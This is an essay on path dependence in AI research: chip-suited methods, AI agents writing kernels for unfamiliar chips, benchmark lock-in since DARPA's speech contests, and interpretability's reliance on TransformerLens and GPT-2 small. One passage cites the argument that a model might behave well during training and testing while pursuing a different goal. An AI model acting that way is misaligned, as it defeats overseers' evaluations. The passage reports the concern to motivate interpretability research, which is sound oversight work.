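The hardware lottery would do little harm if the winning ideas were also the best ones. Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg, two Google DeepMind engineers, present this argument on the blog Computer Architecture Today before explaining why they doubt it. Some AI researchers, most famously Richard Sutton, hold that the methods that make the best use of more computing power always win in the end. On this view, deep learning "won fair and square" because its results kept improving as researchers used more chips. A common platform also lets an improvement to a single kernel speed up the work of thousands of people.

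The last ten years support this view fairly well. Deep learning has beaten its rivals on speed and has also done things that none of them had come close to doing. Suiting the hardware is also a real merit in a method that people want to use now. The transformer, the architecture behind most language models, suits GPUs by design rather than by luck. Google's researchers designed it in 2017 partly so that it could process a whole text at once on GPUs, while earlier networks had to read one word after another.

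Companies have also tried alternatives to the transformer, whose attention layers compare each word with all the earlier ones. This takes a lot of computation in long texts. Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao published in 2023, keeps a running summary of the text instead. AI21 Labs, Nvidia and Alibaba have since released large language models that replace many of their attention layers with Mamba or similar designs. Most of these models keep some attention layers, which suggests that attention does something useful that the replacements do not yet match. The transformer's position is therefore probably not due only to chips that suit it.

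But these alternatives succeeded partly by adapting to the chips. In 2024, Gu and Dao redesigned Mamba to do more of its work through matrix multiplication, which made training faster. The replacements tried at scale are therefore the ones that could be turned into arithmetic that GPUs do well. We can learn little from them about ideas that cannot be converted this way, which are the ones the hardware lottery would hide.

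Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg worry mainly about those ideas. The brain appears to work with sparse signals, in which few cells are active at a time, and its arithmetic looks nothing like a dense matrix multiplication. Nobody has shown that a brain-like computer is a better route to AI, but these differences are a reason to fund a few larger trials, much as the stellarator results are in fusion. The engineers prefer a middle course of making successful chips more flexible, as Nvidia did when it made its graphics chips programmable for scientists.

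The hardware lottery also affects researchers unequally. DeepSeek's V4 model uses a new form of attention that needs its own kernels, and a company that size has the resources to write them. A doctoral student with an equally unusual idea usually lacks those resources and is likely to choose a project that existing kernels support.

### Can coding agents write the missing kernels?

AI coding agents, which write and test code with little supervision, could remove much of the work of switching to another framework or language. Jarred Sumner, who created the JavaScript tool Bun, reported in July 2026 that he had used them to port 535,496 lines of code in 11 days, which would take a human team far longer. If agents can move software that quickly, the time needed to switch may no longer be a serious obstacle.

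Writing kernels for a new chip differs from porting a program. Someone porting a program has a working version to follow and usually a large set of tests, and the port succeeds if it behaves the same way and runs at an acceptable speed. A kernel has to be correct too, but its purpose is speed, which depends on details of the chip. Agents have seen a great deal of public code for Nvidia's chips and very little for a new one. Some makers also keep the details private. Google, for instance, does not publish the TPU's basic instructions, so outsiders have to program it through other layers of software.

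For *KernelGenBench*, Zang, Tao and colleagues (2026) asked several AI systems to write Triton kernels for 110 standard PyTorch operations on six kinds of chip. AutoKernel, an agent specialised in this work, produced correct kernels for 87% of the operations on an Nvidia chip and for only 25% on one from the Chinese company Iluvatar CoreX. Since the operations and the language were the same, the drop must come from the chip, its software or the agent's lack of experience with them.

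Even correct kernels were often slow. On the Nvidia chip, Claude Code running Anthropic's Opus 4.6 model wrote correct versions of 94% of the routines from Nvidia's mathematics library, but on average they ran at about half the speed of the originals. Zang and colleagues ran most agents only once, for at most 30 minutes per operation, and newer models have since come out, so current agents would probably do better.

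Poor quality on unfamiliar chips is a bigger obstacle than cost. For each correct kernel, the specialised agents used about five million tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. The whole study used 15 billion tokens and cost about $20,000, so at its average price per token a correct kernel cost around $7, far less than an engineer's time.

*Compiler-Grounded Hierarchical Diagnosis for LLM-Based Triton Kernel Optimization* (2026) reports more encouraging results from using a language model to improve kernels for a neural processing unit, a chip built only for AI. The resulting kernels were on average 2.6 times as fast as those in the chip's existing PyTorch library. But 13 of the 35 were slower, so a user would have to test each one before relying on it. Faster kernels also do not guarantee a faster model, because a new kernel can interfere with the way frameworks merge neighbouring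 operations. *KForge* (2026), which describes a system that writes kernels for four kinds of chip, therefore also measures the speed of complete models.

The tests available to agents favor popular methods, as the chips do. *AccelOpt* (2025), which used an agent to improve kernels for Amazon's AI chips, found no collection with good enough kernels to start from. It assembled 14, of which 13 came from transformers.

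Agents may therefore help people with new ideas more than people with new chips. Zang and colleagues also tested 50 specialised kernels from vLLM, a program for running language models, without showing the agents the original code. Claude Code got 68% right on the Nvidia chip, and those ran about as fast as the originals. A researcher who needs an unusual operation is in a similar situation, which suggests that a student without an expert colleague could now often get a usable kernel. But if agents write good kernels for Nvidia's chips and poor ones for everyone else's, they give that student another reason to stay with Nvidia. A maker of a very different chip would still need its own engineers to write the first good kernels, which agents could then learn from.

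## Did shared benchmarks narrow machine learning to one approach?

Machine learning researchers whose idea runs well on the available chips still have to convince other researchers, mostly by getting a good score on a benchmark. Benchmarks seem a weaker source of lock-in than a tokamak or an accelerator, because most are free and researchers need no new training to switch to a different one. They can hold a field to one approach only if reviewers, funders and employers use the scores to decide whose work counts as progress.

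### How defence funders started the common task

Speech recognition research in the United States had been short of money since 1969, when John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, compared its appeal to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) describes how the funding returned with conditions. In 1985 Allen Sears, a programme manager at DARPA, the US military's research agency, proposed a contest in which teams would write programs to transcribe recordings they had never heard. The team with the most accurate program would win the grant, and every team would have to share its methods.

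This became the "common task" method, which works in four steps:

1. The organisers publish a task and a set of examples with the right answers, such as recordings with transcripts.
2. Each team uses those examples to build its system.
3. The organisers run every system on a test set, which they have kept hidden.
4. A program scores the results by a fixed formula, and the organisers publish the ranking.

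For speech, the formula was the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. A system that gets 60 words wrong, misses 25 and adds 15 in a 1,000-word recording has an error rate of 10%.

DARPA began using the method as "an attempt to ensure against fraud", according to a talk abstract from AAAS (2011), the American scientific society. Researchers found it insulting at first. But Campolo (2025), in *State-of-the-Art*, repeats the linguist Mark Liberman's recollection that they were soon testing their own systems as often as they could, because the instant feedback was addictive.

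In the first contest, in 1987, a system of hand-written rules from Carnegie Mellon University competed against a hidden Markov model, which uses statistics about sounds to work out the most probable words. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering", but the statistical system won narrowly. It won easily a year later, when five more teams took part. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues that DARPA's money and authority made the method standard in AI and helped move the field from symbolic rules to machine learning. The earliest benchmark therefore weakened the hold of an established approach.

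### How few datasets researchers use

Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, measured how evenly researchers spread their work over the datasets available to them. They used Papers With Code, a public catalogue of machine learning papers, and grouped 26,691 papers into 133 tasks such as face recognition. For each task they calculated a Gini coefficient, the measure that economists use for income inequality:

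Gini = average difference in use between two datasets ÷ (2 × average use per dataset)

A Gini coefficient of 0 means that researchers use all of a task's datasets equally, and 1 means that every paper uses the same one. Suppose a task has five datasets, which researchers have used 55, 25, 10, 5 and 5 times. The average difference in use between two datasets is 24 and the average use is 20, so the Gini is 24 divided by twice 20, or 0.60. The median for real tasks in 2020 was also 0.60. After allowing for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015.

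They also found that researchers often make datasets for their own task but then use somebody else's. The table gives the figures for the median task in each group.

| | Papers' use of datasets borrowed from another task | Datasets in use that researchers made for the task |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 57.8% | 62.5% |
| Computer vision | 71.9% | 53.3% |
| Language | 27.4% | 76.0% |
| General methods | 74.1% | 52.6% |

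Image generation was an extreme case, with only 7.49% of papers testing their systems on datasets designed for that task. Across the whole catalogue, datasets introduced by just twelve institutions accounted for more than half of the 43,140 recorded uses.

Some concentration is healthy, because a benchmark can compare different groups' work only if they all use it. The trend was also weaker in language research, where even its direction depended on how Koch and colleagues set up their statistical model. Koch (2023), in a summary also titled *Reduced, Reused, and Recycled*, stressed that the risks he drew from these figures, such as researchers misjudging their own progress, were possible implications, not findings. A field can also try many methods on a few datasets, so whether benchmarks narrowed the methods too is a separate question.

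### The argument that benchmarks produced a monoculture

Koch and Peterson argue that shared benchmarks did narrow machine learning to one approach. They interviewed 45 people, including the officials who introduced the DARPA contests, and searched about 90,000 papers published at 14 leading conferences between 1993 and 2018 for signs of five different approaches.

For roughly 25 years, machine learning researchers shared benchmarks and still used a variety of methods. Decision trees, Bayesian networks, support vector machines and neural networks were each popular for a time, and none was far ahead on accuracy with the data and computers of the time. Reviewers also cared about qualities other than accuracy. Many papers included a learning curve, a graph of how accuracy rises with the number of training examples, so methods that could learn from little data got credit for it. Tables of final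 accuracy scores have largely replaced those graphs.

The change came after 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won the annual contest on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, with an error rate over ten percentage points lower than any competitor's. In Koch and Peterson's data, the number of papers on deep learning rose sharply from 2013, while the number on each of the other approaches stayed flat, so their share of the fast-growing field shrank.

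Koch and Peterson's explanation begins with career incentives. If a paper needs a record score to appear in a good conference, the safest plan is to improve the current best system slightly. Companies had a similar incentive. A scientist at Apple told them that adding data and computing power was the easiest option, because it guaranteed some improvement. A later version of the work, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, adds that deep learning and benchmarks reinforced each other. Large networks get the best scores but are hard to understand, so reviewers have little else to judge them by.

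The interviews make this mechanism believable, but the paper counts cannot confirm it, because they would look much the same if researchers had dropped methods that worked less well, which would be convergence rather than lock-in. The counts also put every neural network in one category, although the designs within it differ a great deal. Benchmarks alone were not enough to narrow the field, since they had existed for a quarter of a century before the narrowing began, when one approach moved far ahead.

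However, Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine learning researcher who contributed to *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), said that deep learning carried a lot of stigma and that it took striking results on a familiar benchmark to start changing minds. He thought acceptance might have taken many more years without ImageNet. The evidence therefore supports a more limited claim than Koch and Peterson's. Benchmarks speed up the move to whichever approach is ahead, and anything the score leaves out, such as how much data a method needs or whether anyone can explain its answers, counts for little. Koch and Peterson say that nobody can determine whether a monoculture is better or worse at producing knowledge.

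### The tax on newcomers

A benchmark score depends on both a method's merit and how much people have tuned it. Researchers have spent years tuning established methods, and a new method needs comparable tuning before it can compete.

Suppose a standard method first scored 60 on a benchmark and many groups have since raised its score to 80. A new method scores 65 on its first attempt, which is better than the standard method did at the same stage. But it is 15 points short of the record, and a group that can add 3 points a year will need five years to catch up, longer than many doctorates last. A student who adds half a point to the standard method can publish within months. When reviewers insist on record scores, working on the better method is therefore worse for a student's career. A lack of tuning can make a good idea look bad, just as a missing kernel can.

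David Donoho, a statistician at Stanford, suspects in *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023) that shared benchmarks did help deep learning crowd out its rivals. He argues that other methods would have improved similarly if companies had spent as much on them. He also says researchers now know of designs that are easier to explain and cheaper to run and that could have matched AlexNet's result in 2012. If someone had entered one, it might have received the investment instead. His view is notable because he strongly supports benchmark contests. But researchers identified those designs later, knowing what AlexNet had achieved, and matching its 2012 score falls far short of what its successors can do.

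### How neural networks overtook statistical translation

In machine translation, a new approach had to compete with a highly tuned one. Until the mid-2010s the best systems were statistical. They learned a large table of phrases and their likely translations, and combined it with a separate model of fluent text. Engineers had spent more than a decade adjusting these parts, and an annual workshop compared systems on the same news articles. The usual score, BLEU, runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many of a system's short word sequences also appear in a human translation.

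In 2014 Ilya Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le at Google translated English into French with neural networks alone. They scored 34.8, against 33.3 for an ordinary statistical system and 37.0 for the best one, which was highly tuned. When they used their networks only to choose among an older system's suggestions, they scored 36.5. The networks alone fell short of the best system partly because they could produce only the 80,000 most common French words, a limit that statistical systems had long had ways around.

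Other researchers quickly removed these weaknesses. They split rare words into pieces, let the network look back at the relevant part of the original sentence, and made extra training examples by translating ordinary text from the target language back into the source language. Among systems that used only the supplied training data in the 2016 contest, the University of Edinburgh's neural systems were best or tied for best in seven of the eight translation directions they entered. Google began moving its public translation service to neural networks that autumn.

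In 2017 Philipp Koehn and Rebecca Knowles reported that neural translation still did worse than statistical translation unless it had about 15 million words to learn from. Two years later Rico Sennrich and Biao Zhang adapted a neural system to small datasets and beat the statistical method with far less data. Much of the weakness had come from using settings suited to large datasets.

The tax delayed neural translation by about two years but did not stop it. Neural translation had unusual advantages, though. Google employed some of its inventors, it ran well on GPUs, and deep learning had already succeeded with images and speech, so people expected it to improve. A method without a rich sponsor or well-known related methods might never have improved on its first score. Nobody knows how many methods have been abandoned at that stage, because they leave little trace.

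### The defence from faster research

Donoho argues mainly that benchmarks make research faster. He attributes recent progress in AI to three practices that became nearly effortless in the 2010s: sharing data, sharing code that others can run, and competing on a common task with a public ranking. He calls the combination "frictionless reproducibility". A researcher who hears of a result can rerun the experiment within minutes and start changing it.

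According to Donoho, progress is slower wherever shared data, shared code or a common task is missing. Without a common task, researchers have no agreed problem to work on together. The Netflix contest for predicting film ratings, which ended in 2009, had data and a ranking, but entrants did not have to publish their code, so others could not build on it directly. In private medical research, outsiders often cannot get the data. Donoho compares whole fields that differ in many other ways, so his evidence is suggestive at best. Still, his account of how the practices work is convincing, and speech recognition after 1987 fits it.

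If he is right, benchmarks also make it easier to enter a field, which seems to contradict the burden on newcomers. Both can be true because a benchmark's dataset and its code have different effects. A dataset with a score works for any method that can produce an answer, so it resembles the shared tool that served two topics equally well and made moving between them easier. The shared code that comes with the benchmark mostly serves the leading method. A student with a variation on that method can reuse nearly everything, whereas a student with an unrelated idea can use the data and the score but has to write the rest.

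### Why heavily reused tests still gave sound rankings

A test set gives an unbiased estimate of accuracy only if the people designing a system have not learned from it. Most machine learning research breaks this rule because its benchmarks have public test sets, and thousands of teams have read one another's scores before designing their next model.

Reusing a test set can inflate scores considerably. If researchers choose 100 models in advance and test them on 10,000 images, all the measured scores should fall within about two percentage points of the true values, at 95% confidence. The guarantee is much weaker if each designer sees the earlier scores. In the worst case, according to *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021), the false gain can grow roughly with the square root of the number of models divided by the number of test examples. For 100 models that is √(100 ÷ 10,000), or about ten percentage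 points, and after 10,000 models the score might be meaningless.

The rankings have held up in practice. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues closely followed the original procedures to make new test sets for ImageNet and for a smaller image collection, CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell by more than ten points on ImageNet, so the old scores had been too high as estimates of accuracy, but the models that had done better on the old test generally did better on the new one. The newest models did not lose the most, as they should have if teams had mainly been learning the quirks of the old test, because their designers had had the longest to adapt to it.

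*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) attributes part of the reliability of heavily reused test sets to the similarity of the models tested on them. Suppose one model gets 76% of 10,000 images right and another gets 75%. If their mistakes were unrelated, the lead would be only about 1.6 times its typical random error, too little to trust. If the models differ on just 500 images, with the better one right on 300 and the other on 200, the same lead is about 4.5 times the random error. However, a field gets similar models when nearly everyone uses the same approach. Comparisons may be less reliable when someone introduces a new approach, because its models would be very different from the existing ones.

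Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, bases his defence of benchmarks on the stable rankings. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, he accepts most of the ethical criticism, including that benchmarks favour large companies and rely on poorly rewarded labour. His scientific argument is that researchers may try anything they like as long as they settle disagreements with a common test. The tests have identified better models reliably enough for the field to build on the results.

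*Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025), which criticises giving AI systems exams written for people, agrees with Hardt that the rankings are dependable, but only for models trained on the same data and tested on related tasks. Companies now train language models on different and mostly secret data, which may include the test questions. Hardt's defence is therefore stronger for the benchmarks of the 2010s than for the ones companies now quote when they release a model.

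### Why no single benchmark lasts

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. Researchers made Fashion-MNIST, a set of pictures of clothing, because an older test of handwritten digits had become too easy. The language benchmark GLUE appeared in 2018, and its creators published a harder successor about a year later.

By 2023, saturation of traditional benchmarks was common enough that Stanford researchers listed it among the top ten findings of a report that Campolo cites.

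Campolo points out that replacing one benchmark with another leaves the larger system unchanged. When scores on a benchmark approach the maximum, researchers design a harder one and the ranking continues. A field can therefore be locked into judging research by benchmark scores without being locked into any particular benchmark.

### The four questions applied to benchmarks

Researchers often choose a particular benchmark for reasons that have little to do with how they use it, as in image generation papers that rely on borrowed datasets. Most tasks have datasets made specially for them, though Koch and colleagues did not test whether these are better. Using another benchmark takes little effort, but one researcher gains little from a score that nobody else reports. A particular benchmark does keep its users, but usually not for long. They leave quickly once scores are close to the maximum,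 because they can no longer set a record. Other defects have much less effect. Koch reports that researchers went on using two large face datasets long after their owners had withdrawn them for including people who had not consented, partly because the withdrawals got little publicity.

The habit of ranking research by scores began for good reasons. Before 1987, rival camps in AI had no agreed way to settle disputes, and funders could not tell whether they were paying for progress. The need for a common measure remains, although large companies now fund their own research and do not have to justify the spending to DARPA.

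Koch and Peterson say that record results became a requirement for acceptance at the main conferences, though not the only one. A researcher who leaves the dominant approach and submits a clever explanation with a mediocre score therefore takes a risk that colleagues do not, and that risk shrinks only if reviewers change their standards together. Prominent critics have less to lose. Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht compared deep learning to alchemy in 2017 while accepting a prize at one of those conferences.

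It is harder to name a better way of judging research. Critics of benchmarks often favour peer review and theory, but AI relied on informal judgement of that kind until the 1980s, and it produced feuds and inflated promises. *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) proposes judging a paper by its central idea, with experiments designed to test that idea. This might protect an untuned method, but no field has tried it at scale. As a smaller change, reviewers could go back to asking for learning curves, along with details of the computing and tuning that went into each result. A new method that learns faster or has had far less tuning would then have evidence in its favour before it holds a record.

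Researchers have responded to evidence of overused, biased or saturated benchmarks mainly by making new ones, rather than by relying on benchmarks less. In 2021 NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, opened a track for datasets and benchmarks. Researchers may be satisfied with this method, or they may keep using it because anyone who abandoned it alone would be at a serious disadvantage. That disadvantage makes some lock-in likely, but no one has shown that machine learning would have progressed faster under another system. The case that reliance on benchmarks does harm is strongest where there is no agreed way to score the quality that matters, which may be true of AI safety.

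## Do shared tools and models steer interpretability research?

Benchmarks have shaped interpretability research less than they have shaped machine learning as a whole, because interpretability researchers have had few agreed ways to score one another's work. These researchers depend more on shared software and a few widely studied language models. An interpretability experiment needs a model whose internal activity researchers can read and change, and software that lets them do so while the model is running.

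Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) describe a simple example of activation patching in *NNsight and NDIF*. They gave Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B two unfinished sentences, one about the city where the Louvre stands and one about the city where the Colosseum stands. In one early layer, they replaced the model's activations for "Louvre", the intermediate numbers it computes, with its activations for "Colosseum". The model then completed the Louvre sentence with "Rome" instead of "Paris". This shows that, by that layer, the activations for the building's name carry information that the model uses to choose the city.

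Commercial services usually return only a model's output, so customers cannot study its internal computations. Outside researchers need an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download.

### The software, the models and the courses

One of the main tools is TransformerLens, a free library that the researcher Neel Nanda first developed. Sawant and Krejčí (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* that ordinary machine learning software is made for training models, not for taking them apart. TransformerLens adds hooks, which are points throughout a model where a researcher's own code can record, change or delete activations. The first example in its instructions loads the model GPT-2 small with one line of code and records its activations with another.

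OpenAI released GPT-2 small in 2019. It has 124 million parameters, so it runs on a laptop. The non-profit group EleutherAI designed the Pythia suite for research and released it in 2023. Its models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained them on the same text in the same order and published copies saved at many points during training, so researchers can compare models of different sizes or see when an ability first appears.

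Larger models need a different arrangement, because a model with 530 billion parameters takes about a terabyte of GPU memory, spread over many chips. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built nnsight, a library that works with any network written in PyTorch, and the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service with funding from the US National Science Foundation. NDIF keeps large models loaded on shared machines. A researcher writes an experiment in nnsight and sends it to NDIF, which runs it and returns the results. In their tests, this was faster than loading the model on a dedicated machine for models with about 3 billion parameters or more.

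Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compare NDIF to the instruments and databases that other sciences fund jointly. NDIF restricts its users less than a collider does, because it can run almost any experiment that a researcher could write for a private copy of the model. But it hosts only some models, so its managers influence which large models outsiders study.

Newcomers often learn these tools in courses. ARENA, a training programme for technical AI safety work, teaches interpretability through exercises in TransformerLens and has a tutorial on nnsight. Such courses could influence the field more than their size suggests, because its direction depends heavily on where new researchers start. However, there seems to be no published evidence on how many interpretability researchers began this way, or whether they keep using the tools and models they learned on.

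### How a circuit in GPT-2 small became a standard test

A circuit is a set of components inside a network that together produce a particular behaviour. The best-known example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studies how GPT-2 small completes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

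The explanation concerns attention heads, of which GPT-2 small has 12 in each of its 12 layers. Each head determines which earlier words the model draws on at that point and what it copies from them. Wang and colleagues wrote a second version of every sentence with three unrelated names, so that it had no right answer. They then ran the model on an original sentence, replaced one head's output with its output for the altered sentence, and measured how far the model's preference for the right name fell. By sending the replacement along only one route through the model at a time, they could tell which heads affected the answer directly. They then worked backwards to find the heads that affected those.

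They found that the circuit does three main things:

1. Some heads detect that "John" has already appeared.
2. Other heads use this to steer attention away from "John".
3. A last group looks at the remaining name, "Mary", and copies it to the output.

The full circuit has 26 heads in seven groups, including some unexpected ones. Backup heads copy the name only when the researchers switch off the heads that normally do it, and other heads make the right answer less likely.

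Wang and colleagues tested whether the circuit could do the task alone, whether it included every component the model used, and whether it included any unnecessary ones. They reported that it did better than a simpler circuit but failed the hardest tests. They did not trace the role of the MLP layers, the other main part of a transformer besides attention, although the model could not do the task when they removed every MLP layer after the first.

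Even an incomplete list of the heads in a circuit is useful to someone with a new method for finding circuits, because they can score the method against it. A researcher who tries the method on a newer model has no such list and may first have to make one by hand. Suppose a method returns 30 heads, and 20 of them are among the 26 on the published list. Its precision is 20 ÷ 30, or 67%, and it has found 20 ÷ 26, or 77%, of the listed heads. But if five of the method's other ten heads do contribute to the circuit, its true precision is 83%, and those five discoveries are wrongly scored as mistakes. Scoring against a published list therefore favours methods that agree with the people who wrote it.

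Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) used this kind of comparison to test a new circuit-finding method in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. They ran it on indirect object identification and two other tasks, and scored how much the circuits it found overlapped with reference circuits. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), Moghadasi and Ghaderi call indirect object identification "the canonical interpretability benchmark for GPT-2 small". They say they chose it because the answer is a single word, they could vary the names and objects in the sentence, and they could compare their findings with earlier work.

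Their study shows how one convenient choice leads to others. They loaded GPT-2 small through TransformerLens and used a published collection of sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's activity as a few active features. They examined layer 8 partly because its features were among those others had catalogued most thoroughly. The main run took about ten minutes on a laptop. Without the shared tools, the two researchers might not have done the study, but the tools also influenced which layer they examined.

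Moghadasi and Ghaderi found that a model's failure rate on a familiar test varied with the object named in the sentence. When the object was "the keys", the model failed on 42 of 45 prompts. With seven other objects, such as a book or a drink, it failed on 19 of 255. The failure rate for "the keys" stayed between 75% and 93% when they drew new sets of prompts. By their account, earlier researchers had treated the objects as interchangeable. This is one small study, and it used a stricter measure than Wang and colleagues did, counting any word other than the right name as a failure. Still, a gap that large would matter to anyone who had averaged results over all the objects.

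The same library and model also appear in work on AI systems that do interpretability research. The systems in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) work with tools built on TransformerLens, and the instructions for those tools use GPT-2 small as an example. The standard circuit is a doubtful test for such systems because Wang and colleagues published it in 2022. A system that appears to discover it may only be recalling it from its training data.

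### What it costs to move to another model

Until recently, TransformerLens had a strong influence on which models were easy to study. Its designers wrote a single implementation of the transformer and had to fit every supported model into it. Analysis code written once would then work on all of them, as its migration guide explains. But somebody had to rewrite each new architecture, and any difference from the original could cause errors. A request on the funding site Manifund, *transformerlens bridge funding*, describes the extra work of rewriting and checking. Larson (2026), the library's main maintainer, wrote in *TransformerLens 3.0* that support for new models had "lagged behind the field" and that requests for particular models kept piling up.

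Version 3.0, released in April 2026, keeps each model's original code and connects it to the hooks through an adapter. The library supported about two dozen families of models when version 2.0 came out and now supports 48 architectures, covering about 9,000 models, or roughly 190 per adapter. As with kernels, an adapter for a popular architecture helps far more people than one for an unusual design. Larson is also building a tool that uses Anthropic's Claude to draft adapters, which could make unusual architectures easier to support.

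There are no published figures for how many months new models waited for support, so the table instead shows the work a researcher who now uses GPT-2 small in TransformerLens would have to do to switch.

| Move to | Work involved | Main loss or obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Another supported model | Change the model's name, adjust the settings and rerun | Fewer published results to compare with |
| An open model too large for the researcher's own computers | Rewrite the experiment in nnsight and send it to NDIF | NDIF must host the model |
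| An architecture without an adapter | Write and check an adapter, or use nnsight | Time, and some ready-made analysis code |
| A company's closed model | None that an outsider can do alone | The company must grant access |

Writing the code for an experiment is a small part of the work. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues show that changing three neurons takes six lines of ordinary PyTorch and three lines of nnsight. When they timed four libraries on Llama 3.1 8B, each took about a third of a second to patch activations. TransformerLens took about 21 seconds to load the model and the others took five or six, a difference that hardly matters in a project that lasts months. They concluded that researchers should choose a library for its features, ease of use and fit with their existing work. Choosing for fit with existing work favours whichever library a group already uses.

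Researchers can switch fairly easily between models that a shared library supports. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) repeated an earlier study of how language models handle facts. It started with the TransformerLens versions of GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B because the original study had used them, and the library then made it easy to run the same experiments on Llama 3.1 8B.

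In the earlier arithmetic on shared tools, TransformerLens used to resemble a tool that works for only one topic, while its version 3.0 and nnsight are closer to tools that work for several. But version 3.0 has only preliminary support for Mamba and other designs that replace attention, and although nnsight gives access to any PyTorch network, it doesn't supply the accumulated results that make GPT-2 small attractive.

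### A count of the models in published papers

In a rare count of what interpretability researchers study, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues started from the 411 works cited in a survey of the field and kept 184 papers that ran experiments on open-weight transformers. For each paper, they recorded the largest model studied and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns 25%.

Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied only models that scored below 40%, even though much better open models were available. Researchers also studied smaller models than those being released. In 2019 and 2020, the median open model released was 2.7 times as large as the median model studied, and by 2024 it was 10.3 times as large.

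The count shows that research trailed the best open models but doesn't explain why. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, who were presenting a service meant to remove engineering and infrastructure obstacles, suggest that those obstacles were part of the reason. Many researchers may simply have preferred a model small enough to examine closely. The papers counted come from the reference list of a single survey, and for some models without an exam score, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues estimated one from models of similar size. The figures stop in 2024, before the release of TransformerLens 3.0.

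They did not count the tools or report how many of the papers used GPT-2 small. No other count of either seems to be available, so the share of the field that depends on TransformerLens or GPT-2 small is unknown.

### Dependence on a few companies and one architecture

Outsiders can study only the models that companies or research groups choose to release. Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and OpenAI's GPT-2 appear often in the papers discussed here, and Pythia is unusual because it comes from a non-profit group. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot give access to closed models such as GPT-4 and Claude, but they argue that the companies could adopt it without revealing the models' parameters.

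Some companies already have such tools for their own staff. Anthropic built Garçon, which lets its researchers inspect large models remotely, and it has published features found inside Claude 3 Sonnet. Outsiders can read those results but cannot repeat the experiments, because the model is closed. Unlike ordinary switching costs, this barrier cannot be overcome with retraining or new code. The companies would have to grant access, or governments would have to require it.

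Most of the field also studies only transformers. This is reasonable given their dominance, but it makes it hard to see how much work exists on other architectures. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues left out papers that studied only other architectures. Sawant and Krejčí's review of the field also focuses on transformers and includes related designs only when they are relevant to its methods. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists the transfer of methods beyond transformers among the field's open problems. Hooks and patching would work on almost any network, but much of what researchers have learned with them concerns attention heads, which some newer designs mostly lack.

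### Are researchers searching where the light is?

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), John Wentworth makes a well-known criticism that alignment researchers choose problems for convenience. He begins with the old joke about a drunk man who has lost his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. Wentworth had hoped that alignment researchers would settle on a productive way of working, but he wrote that this hope was "basically dead". In his view, the ideas that spread through the field were those that addressed easy problems, not those most likely to matter.

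GPT-2 small fits the joke fairly well because it is free, small, well documented and familiar to reviewers, but very different from the systems that worry people. Wentworth did not consider interpretability the worst example, though. He thought most of its output was poor, but that the field might plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if it had about ten times as long as it seems to have.

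Interpretability researchers can answer that they ought to study the kind of system companies deploy. Wang and colleagues gave as one reason for their work that language models were already used in important settings. Barez and colleagues describe a growing gap between what models can do and what anyone knows about how they do it. They argue that behavioural tests are not enough, because a model might behave well during training and testing while pursuing a different goal. If the danger comes from current systems, a theory of some ideal future AI would come too late to help.

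This is a good reason to study today's large transformers but a much weaker one to study GPT-2 small, which is seven years old and far less capable. The argument for studying small models must instead be that the findings carry over to other models. Sawant and Krejčí call this the universality hypothesis, the idea that similar networks trained on similar data develop similar circuits. They consider it essential because researchers would otherwise have to start again with every model.

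The evidence from Franco and colleagues is mixed. They traced indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B, a more recent Google model. In GPT-2 small, the circuit depended heavily on the order of the two names, while in Pythia it depended on smaller changes of wording. Their method gave a reliable short description of 63% of the signals passing between components in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia and 31% in Gemma. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and the differences may come from the method. But a researcher who had tested the method only on GPT-2 small would have overestimated how well it works.

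Small models could also be used to check methods against a known answer. GPT-2 small is poorly suited to this because nobody knows its true circuits. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, therefore trained 35 small language models on simple children's stories and released them all. In most of them, only a fixed number of the units in each MLP layer can be active at once, which makes each unit's role much easier to identify. In the main model, only 8 of 8,192 units per layer are active for each word, and automatic descriptions of the units were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for an ordinary model of similar quality. These models are even further from deployed systems than GPT-2 small, and their makers do not claim that results would carry over, but researchers can check a method's answer against units they already know.

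### Could researchers leave these tools and models?

GPT-2 small was a good choice in 2022 because it was freely available, could do an interesting task and was small enough for five people to trace a circuit through it. Those reasons still hold for a student with a laptop, or for a first test of a new method. They are weaker for a well-funded group, which can now load thousands of newer models through the same library. Using only GPT-2 small mainly because earlier papers did is path dependence.

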